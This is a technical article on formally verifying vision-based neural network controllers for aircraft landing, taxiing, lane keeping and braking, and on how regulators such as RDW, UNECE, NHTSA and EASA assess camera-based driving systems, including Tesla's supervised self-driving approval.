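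The 2025 model, by contrast, lets the aircraft change speed instantly. The controller adds a correction proportional to the estimated lag, strong enough that if the percept places the aircraft 5 m too far ahead, the commanded speed drops to zero or below. The equations allow this because they leave out lift, so V can fall while a real aircraft would stall. A proof for a real landing would need a minimum airspeed in the safety property and a contract that rejects any percept that leads to a commanded speed below that minimum.

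Even the reference speed of 10 m/s suits a small drone better than an ordinary light aeroplane, which would stall well before slowing to that speed. Neither landing model includes wind, so airspeed and ground speed are the same. For a real aircraft they differ, and a proof would have to cover both, because lift depends on airspeed and motion relative to the runway depends on ground speed.

The landing images are stills, like the GEM's. The same contract could therefore be used in a proof at 15 m/s if the aircraft flies through the same positions and angles and the real camera adds no blur or delay.

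### What shrinking the conditions gives up

When a proof fails, engineers can improve the network, change the controller or make the analysis less cautious. Both algorithms instead leave the system unchanged and narrow the conditions the proof covers. This gives an operational design domain derived from a proof, but the network handles glare no better than before. Some conditions may also have been removed unnecessarily, since two of the ten landings under removed conditions succeeded.

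The group defends the remaining claim on the grounds that it is testable. The contract specifies which percepts are acceptable in each state, and the domain specifies the conditions in which the contract applies, so anyone with labelled images can look for violations. The failures outside the certified sets, 8 of 10 for the aircraft and 19 of 20 for the drone, support this defence because they show that the boundary separates conditions that really differ. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* points out that an explicit domain also lets a system monitor whether it is operating in conditions for which it is qualified. However, *LARD 2.0* (2026), a collection of runway images for training and testing, observes that landing studies typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator and rarely describe their operational design domain in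 detail.

The defence is sound for tests in the simulator but weaker at a real airport. An ambient light level of 0.6 is a setting in a rendering program, which a crew can't read off an instrument. Someone would have to relate it to measurable quantities such as brightness and the sun's position. The domain also covers only the factors that the group varied. Worn runway markings or a dirty lens could cause errors at any light level, and the proof wouldn't reveal them. According to the preprint, the guarantee also assumes that conditions in service have the same distribution as those in the data.

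In January 2024, Quanta Magazine reported that the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the guarantees while landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and that Boeing planned to try them on an experimental aeroplane that year. Dragos Margineantu, Boeing's chief AI technologist, said that simulations with the method had improved the aircraft's alignment before landing. He said one of the biggest challenges was the uncertainty in the team's own estimates, because most errors come from things people wrongly believe they know.

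Another option is to change the controller instead of the claim. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a neural network controller with a loss function that penalises unsafe behaviour, and focus the training on critical examples. They tested it on simulated aeroplane landings in X-Plane 11 and on lane following, in simulation and with a small physical car. Their guarantee combines reachable sets with statistical bounds, so it too is part proof and part estimate from data. Combining the two approaches would make sense for AutoLand, because the removed light conditions show where the controller or the network most needs further training. A new proof could then show how much of the lost domain the training has recovered.

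## Verifying the network itself with an image generator

Perception contracts leave conformance to testing because nobody has a formula for s, the step from the world to the image. For their semi-probabilistic guarantee, Ma and colleagues get around this by training a second neural network to generate the images. This image generator G takes the vehicle's state x and a few free inputs λ, which stand for everything else that changes the picture. Unlike the camera, G is an explicit formula, so it can be joined to the vision network h to form a single network h(G(x, λ)), whose input is a handful of numbers instead of thousands of pixels. Verification tools can then bound the percept for all states in a region and all values of λ. The proof covers exactly the images that G can produce, so nobody has to define which arrays of pixels show a road.

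### An aircraft on a runway

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied the method to a Cessna 208B that taxies down a runway at a constant 5 m/s (18 km/h). A camera on the right wing films the runway, and a network estimates the aircraft's sideways position y and heading θ. The steering angle is

δ = −0.74·ŷ − 0.44·θ̂

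where the hats mark the network's estimates, distances are in metres and angles in degrees. The aircraft then moves according to

y(t+1) = y(t) + v·sin(θ(t))·Δt

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + (v/L)·tan(δ(t))·Δt

with 5 m between the front and back wheels. Steering changes the heading first and the position only afterwards. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, give a time step of 0.05 s for this system and a steering angle that changes only once per second.

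The vision network is tiny, and its input is a greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels (128 numbers), reduced from a colour image of 200 × 360 pixels (216,000 numbers). *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) lists this reduction among the simplifications that made the proof tractable.

Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 images from the X-Plane 11 flight simulator. All the images came from the same 200 m of one runway, with positions up to 11 m from the centre line and headings up to 30°. The researchers used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones, so that the first learns to produce realistic images. The generator has two free inputs, meant to capture changes along the runway, such as whether a dash of the centre line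 is in view.

The resulting generator was a convolutional network, which most verification tools of the time could not handle, so the group replaced it with a simpler one with four layers of 256 neurons. Training the small network as a GAN failed because it learned to draw only the gaps between dashes, so the group instead successfully trained it to copy the large generator's output.

The proof divides the states into 128 × 128 cells. If the grid covers the same range as the training images, each cell is about 0.17 m wide and spans 0.47° of heading. For each cell, a verification tool computes the smallest and largest steering angles the joined network can produce for any state in the cell and any λ. Putting these extremes into the equations of motion gives a rectangle that contains every possible next state, and the proof counts every cell the rectangle touches as a possible next cell. A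 cell is safe if no chain of such moves from it leads off the runway, whose edges are 10 m from the centre line.

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any sideways position, as long as its heading is reasonably close to the runway's direction. Near the edges, with the nose pointing outwards, the result is inconclusive. They also tracked forwards in time all starting states within 10 m of the centre line and 10° of its direction. After 16 seconds, the set of reachable cells has shrunk to a small region around the centre line and no longer changes, which makes it an invariant.

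The second result does not imply the first. With perfect percepts, an aircraft on the left edge pointing 10° outwards steers 11.8° to the right, but it still rolls about 0.36 m off the runway before it turns back and ends up near the centre.

### What a higher taxi speed costs

The proof holds only for 5 m/s. At a higher speed, the same uncertainty about the state and the steering spreads over a larger area before the next image. Let a be the width of a cell in metres, b its width in heading and c the range of steering angles that the network can produce there, with angles in radians. If the aircraft holds its steering for a time T, the possible next states spread over about

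heading: b + (v·T/L)·c

position: a + v·T·b + (v²·T²/2L)·c

The last term grows with the square of the speed because a steering error turns the aircraft faster and the aircraft also travels further in the wrong direction. For a range of 2° in the steering angle and T = 1 s, this gives:

| Forward speed | Spread in position | Spread in heading | Cells the aircraft may enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.30 m | 2.5° | up to 21 |
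| 10 m/s | 0.60 m | 4.5° | up to 55 |
| 20 m/s | 1.73 m | 8.5° | up to 240 |

The more cells the aircraft may enter, the more likely one of them leads off the runway, and a single such cell makes the result inconclusive. Smaller cells reduce a, b and part of c, but halving both widths quadruples the number of network analyses. The rest of c comes from the free inputs, which can make the generator draw different images for the same state, so it remains however finely the states are divided.

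The bounds on the steering angle for each cell take the most computation, but they do not depend on v, so they can be reused at another speed if the camera sees the same images. Only the moves between cells have to be recomputed. Updating the steering more often also helps. The spread depends on v·T, so an aircraft that moves four times as fast and steers four times as often has the same spread per update, although a proof over 16 seconds then has to cover four times as many updates.

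The method itself causes part of the spread, because each step starts from whole cells and discards the information about which position went with which heading. Cai and colleagues reduce this loss by chaining several rounds of generator, controller and motion into one large network and bounding them together. For the taxiing aircraft, the final region under the original method was 175% larger than under theirs.

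### Lane following from sampled starting states

Ma (2024) applied the generator to road vehicles in a master's thesis at Washington University in St. Louis, *Towards Verified Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Lane-Following*. Ma combined a lane detector with a steering controller that learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and used a generator to connect the car's state to the images. Ma also used training methods that make a network easier to verify, and proposed using several controllers instead of one for stronger guarantees. Ma reports that these methods verified safety in various scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator while the car still followed its lane well.

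Ma's group then gave up proving safety for every starting state. In their 2025 preprint, they draw 2,000 starting states at random and try to prove, for each one, that the car stays in its lane for K steps whatever values the generator's free inputs take. They then use a slightly more cautious form of Hoeffding's inequality to get a lower bound on the probability that a random start is safe. At 95% confidence, this bound is the share of successful proofs minus 3.0 percentage points, so it is 97% even if all 2,000 proofs succeed. The guarantee covers only K steps from starts drawn from the same distribution.

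The networks are again small. The generator has ten free inputs and draws greyscale images of 8 × 16 pixels, the same size as for the taxiing aircraft. The group lists the low resolution and lack of colour as limitations. The training data cover offsets up to 0.8 m and headings up to 8.6°. The controller first learns to imitate a conventional one. Further training rewards it for keeping the verified bounds on the offset from spreading, first over a few steps and later over more. The resulting probability bounds were higher than those of three other methods for safe learning, while the car drove about as well. The preprint gives no driving speed for the lane-following tests, so K cannot be converted into a length of road.

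### Emergency braking, with speed as a state

Cai and colleagues also introduced a test case with varying speed, in which a car approaches a stationary obstacle. A network estimates the distance from a camera image, and a learned controller uses this estimate and the true speed to set the brakes 20 times per second. For a braking command u between 0 and 1, the car slows at 2.53 + 5.40·u metres per second squared. The state is the distance and speed, and a 100 × 100 grid covers the starting states.

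Speed makes this proof harder too. Suppose the verifier can show only that u lies between 0.9 and 1.0 throughout the stop. The possible stopping distances then differ by up to 0.46 m for a car at 10 m/s and by up to 4.1 m for a car at 30 m/s. A faster car also takes longer to stop, so the proof has to cover more images.

With a greyscale generator, Cai and colleagues proved 2,669 cells safe, found unsafe starts in 3,463 and left 3,868 undecided. Akinwande and colleagues decided all 10,000 and found 6,536 safe. Their program first simulates many drives to find crashes with little computation, then bounds the reachable states forwards, splitting cells that remain unclear. If that fails, it works backwards from the collision. It computes the states from which a crash is possible in the time left and shows that the car can't be in any of them. The backward analysis decided 3,774 of the safe cells.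 The 2,669 cells already known to be safe took less than ten hours on one graphics processor, while those the earlier method left undecided took about 1,030 hours, or 16 minutes each.

After 550 hours with colour images, the group has proved 4,677 cells safe and found unsafe starts in 3,498. Nearly all of the remaining 1,825 still need to be analysed, and the group estimates that the full analysis would take about 3,600 hours.

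These are the strongest results so far for a complete camera-controlled system, but the networks are still far smaller than LaneNet. Images are 32 × 32 pixels, and in the colour version the generator has 29,000 parameters and the vision network 98,000. The original benchmark's vision network has 1.73 million parameters and uses attention, a mechanism common in recent image models. It misjudges the distance by 0.17 m on average, compared with 0.38 m for the smaller network used in the proof. Within about ten hours, the program verified 120 cells with the smaller network but only ten with the larger one, so an engineer who wants a proof currently has to accept less accurate distance estimates.

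*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) describes the same trade-off more generally. Formal reachability analysis works for controllers with hundreds of neurons, while statistical methods handle larger networks but give weaker guarantees. The paper leaves a planner with millions of neurons unverified and instead proves that a small tracking controller keeps the vehicle close to the planned path. However, a camera-driven tracking controller would still have to get its position from a vision network.

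### Do the generated images cover the real ones?

A proof about h(G(x, λ)) applies to the real vehicle only if, for every image the camera may take, the generator can produce that image or one to which the vision network responds in the same way. If the generator never produces a skid mark across the centre line, the proof does not cover that case. The generator may also produce images that could never occur, which can make a proof fail for a safe system. Katz and colleagues found such images near the limits of the free inputs and reduced the range from ±1 to ±0.8, which removes 36% of the possible combinations. They report that this barely affected how well the generator covered the training images.

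To measure coverage, they used the verification tool to find, for each training image, the closest image the generator can produce. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing one pixel from black to white. For the generator they chose, even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. But the generator was trained on these same images, all from one stretch of runway in one simulator, so the close matches are weak evidence that it covers other runways or rain.

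Akinwande and colleagues compared generators on images not used in training. Their own generators, which they call world models, learn to reproduce recorded images directly rather than to produce images that a second network classifies as real.

| System | Generator | Parameters | Typical pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Small GAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
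| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

Identical images have a pixel error of 0 and a structural similarity of 1. The GANs for the braking system reproduce the scene's overall brightness but lose much of its structure, so a complete proof with such a generator covers images that don't look much like the simulator's. The world models' images are closer to the simulator's, but these figures are averages over test images, and coverage depends on the worst-reproduced image. The test images also come from a simulator, and the group states that no formal guarantee connects its generators to a camera.

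Ma and colleagues address this gap with an explicit assumption that, for every state and environment, some generated image lies within a distance ε of the real one. They prove that if the verifier also allows for every change of up to ε to the generated images, its result holds for the real camera. The theorem is correct, but the assumption covers all possible environments, and engineers can only check samples. If 400 new images all lay within ε, one could be 95% confident that more than 99.25% of such images do. At 20 images per second, a failure rate of 0.75% would mean about one image outside ε every seven seconds.

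Increasing ε to be safe brings back the weakness of pixel-by-pixel robustness, because the proof may fail on artificial noise that no camera would produce. Katz and colleagues cite earlier work in which sequences of such noise steered the taxiing aircraft off the runway. They include no such margin in their own proof and leave adding one to future work.

The world models address a different weakness, which is that a GAN's free inputs have no physical meaning, so nobody can tell whether a range of ±0.8 includes low sun. In a world model, each free input is a physical quantity, such as the strength of the light, and its range defines which conditions the proof covers. An engineer can compare that range with the operational design domain. If the generator also receives the speed, and the training images contain motion blur, it could learn to draw the blur.

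A generator does not need to match the camera pixel by pixel, because the controller acts only on the percept. The joined network defines a perception contract:

M(x) = { h(G(x, λ)) : λ within its range }

The verifier proves preservation for this contract. Conformance means that for every real image, the network's percept is one that some generated image also produces. This is easier to satisfy than closeness in pixels, but engineers still need to test it with labelled real images, as they would for any other contract. The generator's advantage is that the contract follows the network's behaviour between the sampled states, where a ball or decision tree fitted to samples can only interpolate.

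Katz and colleagues informally made this kind of comparison and found that the vision network's estimates scatter similarly on simulator and generated images. This doesn't show that the generated images include the rare ones that cause large errors.

Real images remain scarce. For a one-tenth-scale car in a model town, Ma and colleagues adapted their simulator-trained generator with 400 hand-labelled photographs. In their survey, Mitra and colleagues recommend combining a lot of simulated data with a little real data in this way, and warn that guarantees built from recorded data hold only within a narrow operational design domain.

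The survey also describes a method that needs no generator because it calculates the image from the geometry of the scene. The verifier divides space into regions from which a simple camera model records exactly the same image, and follows each region separately. The scene is a computer model made of coloured triangles, and the largest examples, with up to 800 triangle edges, took about an hour. It is clear which images the proof covers, but they look even less like a real road than a GAN's images do.

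Failures found by the verifier transfer to the real system more easily than proofs of safety do. If the verifier finds a state and a setting of λ for which the car crashes, engineers can recreate the situation and see whether the real system fails too, whereas a search that finds no failure gives them no specific situation to recreate. Akinwande and colleagues cite evidence from robotics that failures found in world models do occur in real systems.

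### Measured error frequencies instead of images

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues analyse aircraft taxiing without generating images. They study TaxiNet, a 24-layer network from an experimental Boeing system that works on full colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. They divide the taxiway into five strips and the heading into three ranges, and use 11,108 labelled images to count how often TaxiNet mistakes one strip or range for another. For example, of the 1,972 images in which the aircraft points right, TaxiNet classifies 51.6% correctly, 37.7% as pointing straight ahead and 10.7% as pointing left.

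These frequencies replace the camera and the network in a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one and on chance. The program PRISM then calculates how likely the aircraft is to end up more than 8 m from the centre line or to turn by more than 35°. The size of TaxiNet does not affect this calculation, which takes less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

Multiplying the published frequencies gives a 1.0% chance that an aircraft that starts centred and straight exceeds 35° within two decisions, and a 0.9% chance that it leaves the taxiway within three. No airport would accept such risks, but they reflect the coarseness of the model more than the behaviour of the aircraft, because a single wrong turn in the model moves the aircraft a whole strip sideways, which is 3.2 m if the strips are equally wide. The model also ignores speed, so its probabilities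 apply to a number of decisions and cannot be converted into a risk per hour or adapted to a faster aircraft.

The probabilities also assume that the images are a random sample of what the aircraft will encounter and that errors are independent from one decision to the next. The group states the first assumption openly. The second matters most for an added check on the network's internal values, which 82.1% of the images pass. When an image fails, the system takes another, and it gives up after ten failures in a row. If the images were independent, ten straight failures would happen about three times in 100 million attempts, but glare that makes one image fail will probably make the next nine fail too.

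The model assigns zero probability to errors that never occurred in the data. None of the 398 images from the far left strip led TaxiNet to place the aircraft right of the centre, so the probability of this error in the model is zero, although the data are consistent with a rate of up to 0.75% at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the overall risk, but these leave out the unobserved errors too, and the computation exceeded its two-hour limit for anything longer than four steps.

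A follow-up described in the survey drops the frequencies and allows the network any output. It computes which sequences of outputs would keep the aircraft on the taxiway. Engineers can use these sequences as requirements when they train the network. Because the sequences refer only to the network's outputs, an aircraft can also check the outputs against them while taxiing, without knowing its true position.

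## Official approval of automated lane keeping

Carmakers do not have to prove a safety invariant to sell a car that steers itself. In Europe, a national authority must examine the design and grant type approval before the first car reaches a customer. According to the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, manufacturers in the United States certify their own cars, and the road-safety agency checks them once they are in use. Both systems rely mainly on tests and records of real driving.

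The main legal text for automated lane keeping is UN Regulation No. 157, which entered into force on 22 January 2021. United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to it. The amended text, *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), covers systems that steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without driver input. These systems may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. While the system is on, it drives, and the driver has to take over only when the system signals.

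### One lane-keeping rule for all speeds

The car must stay in its lane and must not unintentionally cross a lane marking, which is measured from the outer edge of the front tyre to the outer edge of the marking. This safety property is like the one in the GEM proofs but stricter, because those proofs track only the centre of the front axle. If the lane is 3.5 m wide between the outer edges of its markings and the car is 1.8 m wide across its tyres, the centre of a car parallel to the lane may be at most 0.85 m from the lane centre.

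The system must also "aim to recover the original safe state of motion" after a disturbance. A decreasing error function would express the same idea, but the regulation does not specify how quickly the car must recover.

The original text limited the speed to 60 km/h. An amendment in force since 4 January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, traces the amendment to a German proposal from 2020. To exceed 60 km/h, a system must be able to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, the automatic stop it makes when the driver doesn't respond. This lets it pull over instead of stopping in a motorway lane. Later amendments have been smaller. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one adopted in June 2025 mainly restricts lane changes.

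The lane-keeping rule is the same at 60 and 130 km/h but much harder to satisfy at the higher speed. With the sideways deceleration of 0.3 g used earlier, a car at the lane centre with 0.85 m of room can stop an outward drift within that distance if its heading is within 7.7° of the lane's direction at 60 km/h, or 3.6° at 130 km/h. The network's heading estimate therefore has to be about twice as accurate at 130 km/h for the same safety margin. The regulation leaves the manufacturer to work out the accuracy needed at each speed.

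### Detection range and following distance

The regulation links speed to perception through detection range, the distance at which the system can "reliably recognise a target" and generate a control signal, allowing for sensor wear over the car's lifetime. The manufacturer uses the forward detection range to derive and declare a maximum speed for good conditions. While driving, the system must lower this maximum if the weather or the state of its sensors requires it.

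The system must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it may operate. If it takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s², the strongest braking that the regulation does not class as an emergency manoeuvre, it needs a detection range of roughly 36 m at 60 km/h, 91 m at 100 km/h and 148 m at 130 km/h. If fog cuts the range to 50 m, its top speed under the same assumptions is roughly 72 km/h.

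For following another car at up to 60 km/h, the regulation has its own formula:

minimum distance = speed × minimum time gap

The minimum time gap for cars rises from 1.1 s at 10 km/h to 1.6 s at 60 km/h. At 50 km/h, or 13.89 m/s, it is 1.5 s, so the car must stay at least 20.8 m behind the one in front. At 10 km/h, about the speed of the GEM, the minimum distance is 3.1 m. Above 60 km/h, national rules apply.

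These distances imply a limit on how late the system can perceive braking ahead, although the regulation does not state one. If the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² and the automated car at 6 m/s², the automated car avoids a collision by starting to brake within about 1.0 s. This limit is almost the same at 10, 30 and 60 km/h because the time gap grows with speed by about enough to offset the automated car's longer braking distance.

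The rule for cars that cut in comes closest to an explicit limit on perception. The system must avoid a collision if the time left before impact exceeds

relative speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

and the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand. If the other car is 10 m/s slower, the threshold is 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m. The first term is the time needed to brake at 6 m/s², which leaves 0.35 s for everything else, including perception.

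All these rules concern other road users. A camera may recognise a car 150 m ahead and still misjudge the lane's direction by two degrees. The regulation also requires the system to ask the driver to take over when lane markings are missing. The system must keep operating while it waits, normally for at least 10 s before it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 m in that time unless it slows down. This procedure starts only if the system detects that the markings are missing, so it does not start if the network reports with high confidence a lane that isn't there.

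The system must also adapt its speed to bad weather and tight bends. The rule on bends would fill a gap in Xu and colleagues' contract between lane keeping and cruise control.

### What an approval authority examines

The manufacturer has to demonstrate compliance in an audit of its safety approach, in track tests and in tests on public roads. The audit matters most for conditions that the tests do not cover. After approval, the manufacturer must manage the system's safety throughout its lifetime.

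| Evidence | What the authority learns | What remains open about perception |
|---|---|---|
| Safety audit | Whether the manufacturer's analysis is convincing, including for untested conditions | The size of the errors, unless the manufacturer supplies limits |
| Track tests | How the car behaves in chosen, repeatable scenarios | States, speeds and light conditions between the scenarios |
| Public road tests | How it behaves in real traffic | Errors too rare to occur during the tests |
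| Reporting in service | Which incidents happen after approval | Errors that the driver or the controller corrected in time |

None of this establishes an invariant, since even a track test covers only one run from one starting state. The tests don't bound perception error either, because a car can stay in its lane despite large errors if they are brief or in a harmless direction. A proof that the system preserves an invariant could form part of the audit, but the lane-keeping rule doesn't require one.

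Where the regulation has no specific rule, the system must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. The regulation offers models of such a driver as guidance. This standard is easier to test than absolute safety, but meeting it is not the same as proving the system safe.

### Rules and standards beyond Regulation No. 157

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published in the Official Journal of the European Union in November 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and brake while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. Such a system can have weaker perception than one under Regulation No 157 and still be safe if the driver notices its errors and reacts in time. Approval therefore depends heavily on how well the car monitors its driver.

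Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization deal with perception more directly. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera blinded by low sun. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to find and reduce the unknown hazards. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers machine learning in road vehicles, including data, training, testing and the safety argument built on them. Both standards describe how to work but do not set a maximum permitted error in offset or heading, a figure that a perception contract could supply.

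The UN has also drafted a regulation on automated driving systems in general and scheduled a vote on it for June 2026. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and in-service reports, so it applies the same kinds of evidence to more vehicles and roads.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

The most closely watched approval of a camera-based system is that of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which the company renamed Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in October 2026. The system handles most driving on motorways and city streets under a driver's supervision. It relies primarily on cameras, while most competitors combine several types of sensor, according to CNA's *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe*.

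RDW approved the system on 10 April 2026 for use in the Netherlands after 18 months of examination. The legal basis was Regulation No. 171 and exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla documented more than 400 requirements and that the programme included over 4,500 track scenarios and 13,000 rides with customers.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes how the authority assessed the system. RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads, in city traffic and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe with the system, and compared them with data from recent Teslas without it. RDW's data experts checked how Tesla had collected the data and reviewed its statistics. For the time being, Tesla has to report on the system every month instead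 of every year.

RDW concluded that the system meets the requirements. In April it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but by June it had changed this to "at least as safe". Both times, its reason was that the car continuously monitors the driver. That is a sensible argument for a supervised system, but monitoring the driver's attention reveals little about how often the network misreads the road.

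By mid-June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands without any "relevant incidents", a term that RDW does not define. If those kilometres were a random sample of future driving, one could be 95% confident that such incidents happen less than once every 8 million km. But the figure reflects the system and its supervising driver together, and all of the driving took place from April to June, so it included no winter fog or snow.

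The statistics that Tesla submitted also caused a dispute. *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (NL Times, 2026) summarises a Reuters investigation in which independent researchers described Tesla's self-published safety figures as misleading marketing. *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that RDW denied that Tesla had provided misleading data and that the responsible minister refused to pause or reopen the approval. RDW's account of its own tests answers part of the criticism, but outsiders can't check the rest because type approval involves commercially sensitive material that RDW does not publish in full.

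The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation, raised a different objection in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). It wrote that the system's functions appear to go beyond even the planned expansion of Regulation No. 171. It already had serious concerns about that expansion.

Speed became a central issue in the negotiations over EU-wide approval. Drivers could set the system to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, and Sweden's transport administration opposed approval unless Tesla removed this ability. Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that in November RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce the margin to 10%. Where the limit is 100 km/h, the maximum falls from 150 to 110 km/h. This cuts the braking distance by 46% and, by the 1/v rule for the GEM, increases the tolerable heading error by about 36%. However,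 the cap arose from a dispute about traffic law, and public accounts don't relate it to what the cameras can see at 110 km/h.

At the start of December 2026, EU-wide approval was still undecided. A committee of the member states was due to discuss it on 15 December and might vote. Approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU population. According to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*, the Danish road authority expects that a rejection would end the Dutch approval, and every national approval based on it, after six months. Jakobi (2026) reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission requires further safety changes first.

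### The American investigation of reduced visibility

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating the American version of the system since October 2024. The agency opened the investigation after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian. It says the system relies "exclusively on vision-based cameras", as quoted in CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

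In 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that the agency takes this step when it has enough information to suggest that a safety defect may be real and significant. The agency has not yet found that the cars are defective.

The analysis focuses on the software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect the poor visibility or warned the driver only immediately before impact. In the additional crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the software, but Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the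 update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

In terms of perception contracts, the warning software must detect when the car leaves the range of environments E in which the network can be trusted, using the same cameras that the glare or fog impairs. A safety argument that restricts a system to clear conditions fails if the car can't detect that conditions are no longer clear, even if the system's operational design domain comes from a proof.

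A failure rate cannot be calculated from the nine crashes because nobody has published how far the cars drove in fog or glare, and NHTSA suspects that limitations in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. The common pattern is more informative than the number of crashes because it points to one mechanism that engineers can test. In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests for information. According to 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese article based on Electrek's reporting, some of these concern an internal document about radar and a 2024 change that turned the visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound.

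The American findings do not apply directly to Europe. RDW says the two software versions are not comparable, and its tests included extreme weather. But poor visibility is a physical problem for the cameras on both continents, so Europe's monthly reports would be more useful if they listed visibility warnings and missed vehicles as well as incidents.

### What aviation asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes further than the road rules by asking for evidence about the network itself. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to define the operational design domain, show that their data cover it, and verify that the trained network is stable and robust. It also asks for generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse the network may perform in service than on its training data. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on turning this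 guidance into detailed specifications.

Aviation has accepted formal methods as evidence for conventional software since 2011, under the DO-333 standard. The concept paper treats them as one possible way to verify a network's stability and robustness, a use that EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined in a 2023 joint report, but the guidance doesn't require such proofs.

Neither type of evidence is enough on its own to bound a landing system's perception error. A robustness proof does not show that the network's output is correct. A generalisation bound assumes that conditions in service resemble those in the data, and for networks of realistic size it is often too loose to be useful. Even for a small network, Sun and colleagues' bound for the quadcopter exceeded 100%.

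### Are tests and monitoring enough?

RDW's decision reflects the view that they are, at least for a supervised system. Extensive tests show how the complete car behaves, including the effects of tyres, delays and camera faults that a bicycle model leaves out. Monthly reports can reveal problems that the tests missed, and the authority can then impose measures on the manufacturer. Defenders of this approach can also point out that perception contracts rely on sampling too, because engineers have to test conformance.

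Critics can reply that this evidence does not limit how often rare perception failures might occur. To show with 95% confidence that a dangerous failure happens less than once per 100 million km, a manufacturer would need 300 million km without one. That is about 170 times the distance in the European data that RDW used. A software update could change the failure rate, so the count would have to start again unless the manufacturer showed that the old data still applied. Monitoring finds such failures only after they have happened on public roads, and the American investigation suggests that a car may not detect them.

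The critics' case is stronger for systems under Regulation No. 157, because the driver isn't watching the road and can't correct a perception error. The tests support a claim that a system with a supervising driver is about as safe as comparable ones, which is roughly what RDW now claims, but they don't support removing that supervision at 130 km/h.

Authorities could narrow the gap before a complete proof exists. Regulation No. 157 already makes manufacturers derive a maximum speed from a declared detection range. Authorities could also require them to declare the largest errors in offset and heading that their controller tolerates at each speed, and to test the network against those limits on cars with an independent position sensor. Each test drive would then reveal errors that came close to causing a lane departure, even if the car stayed in its lane.
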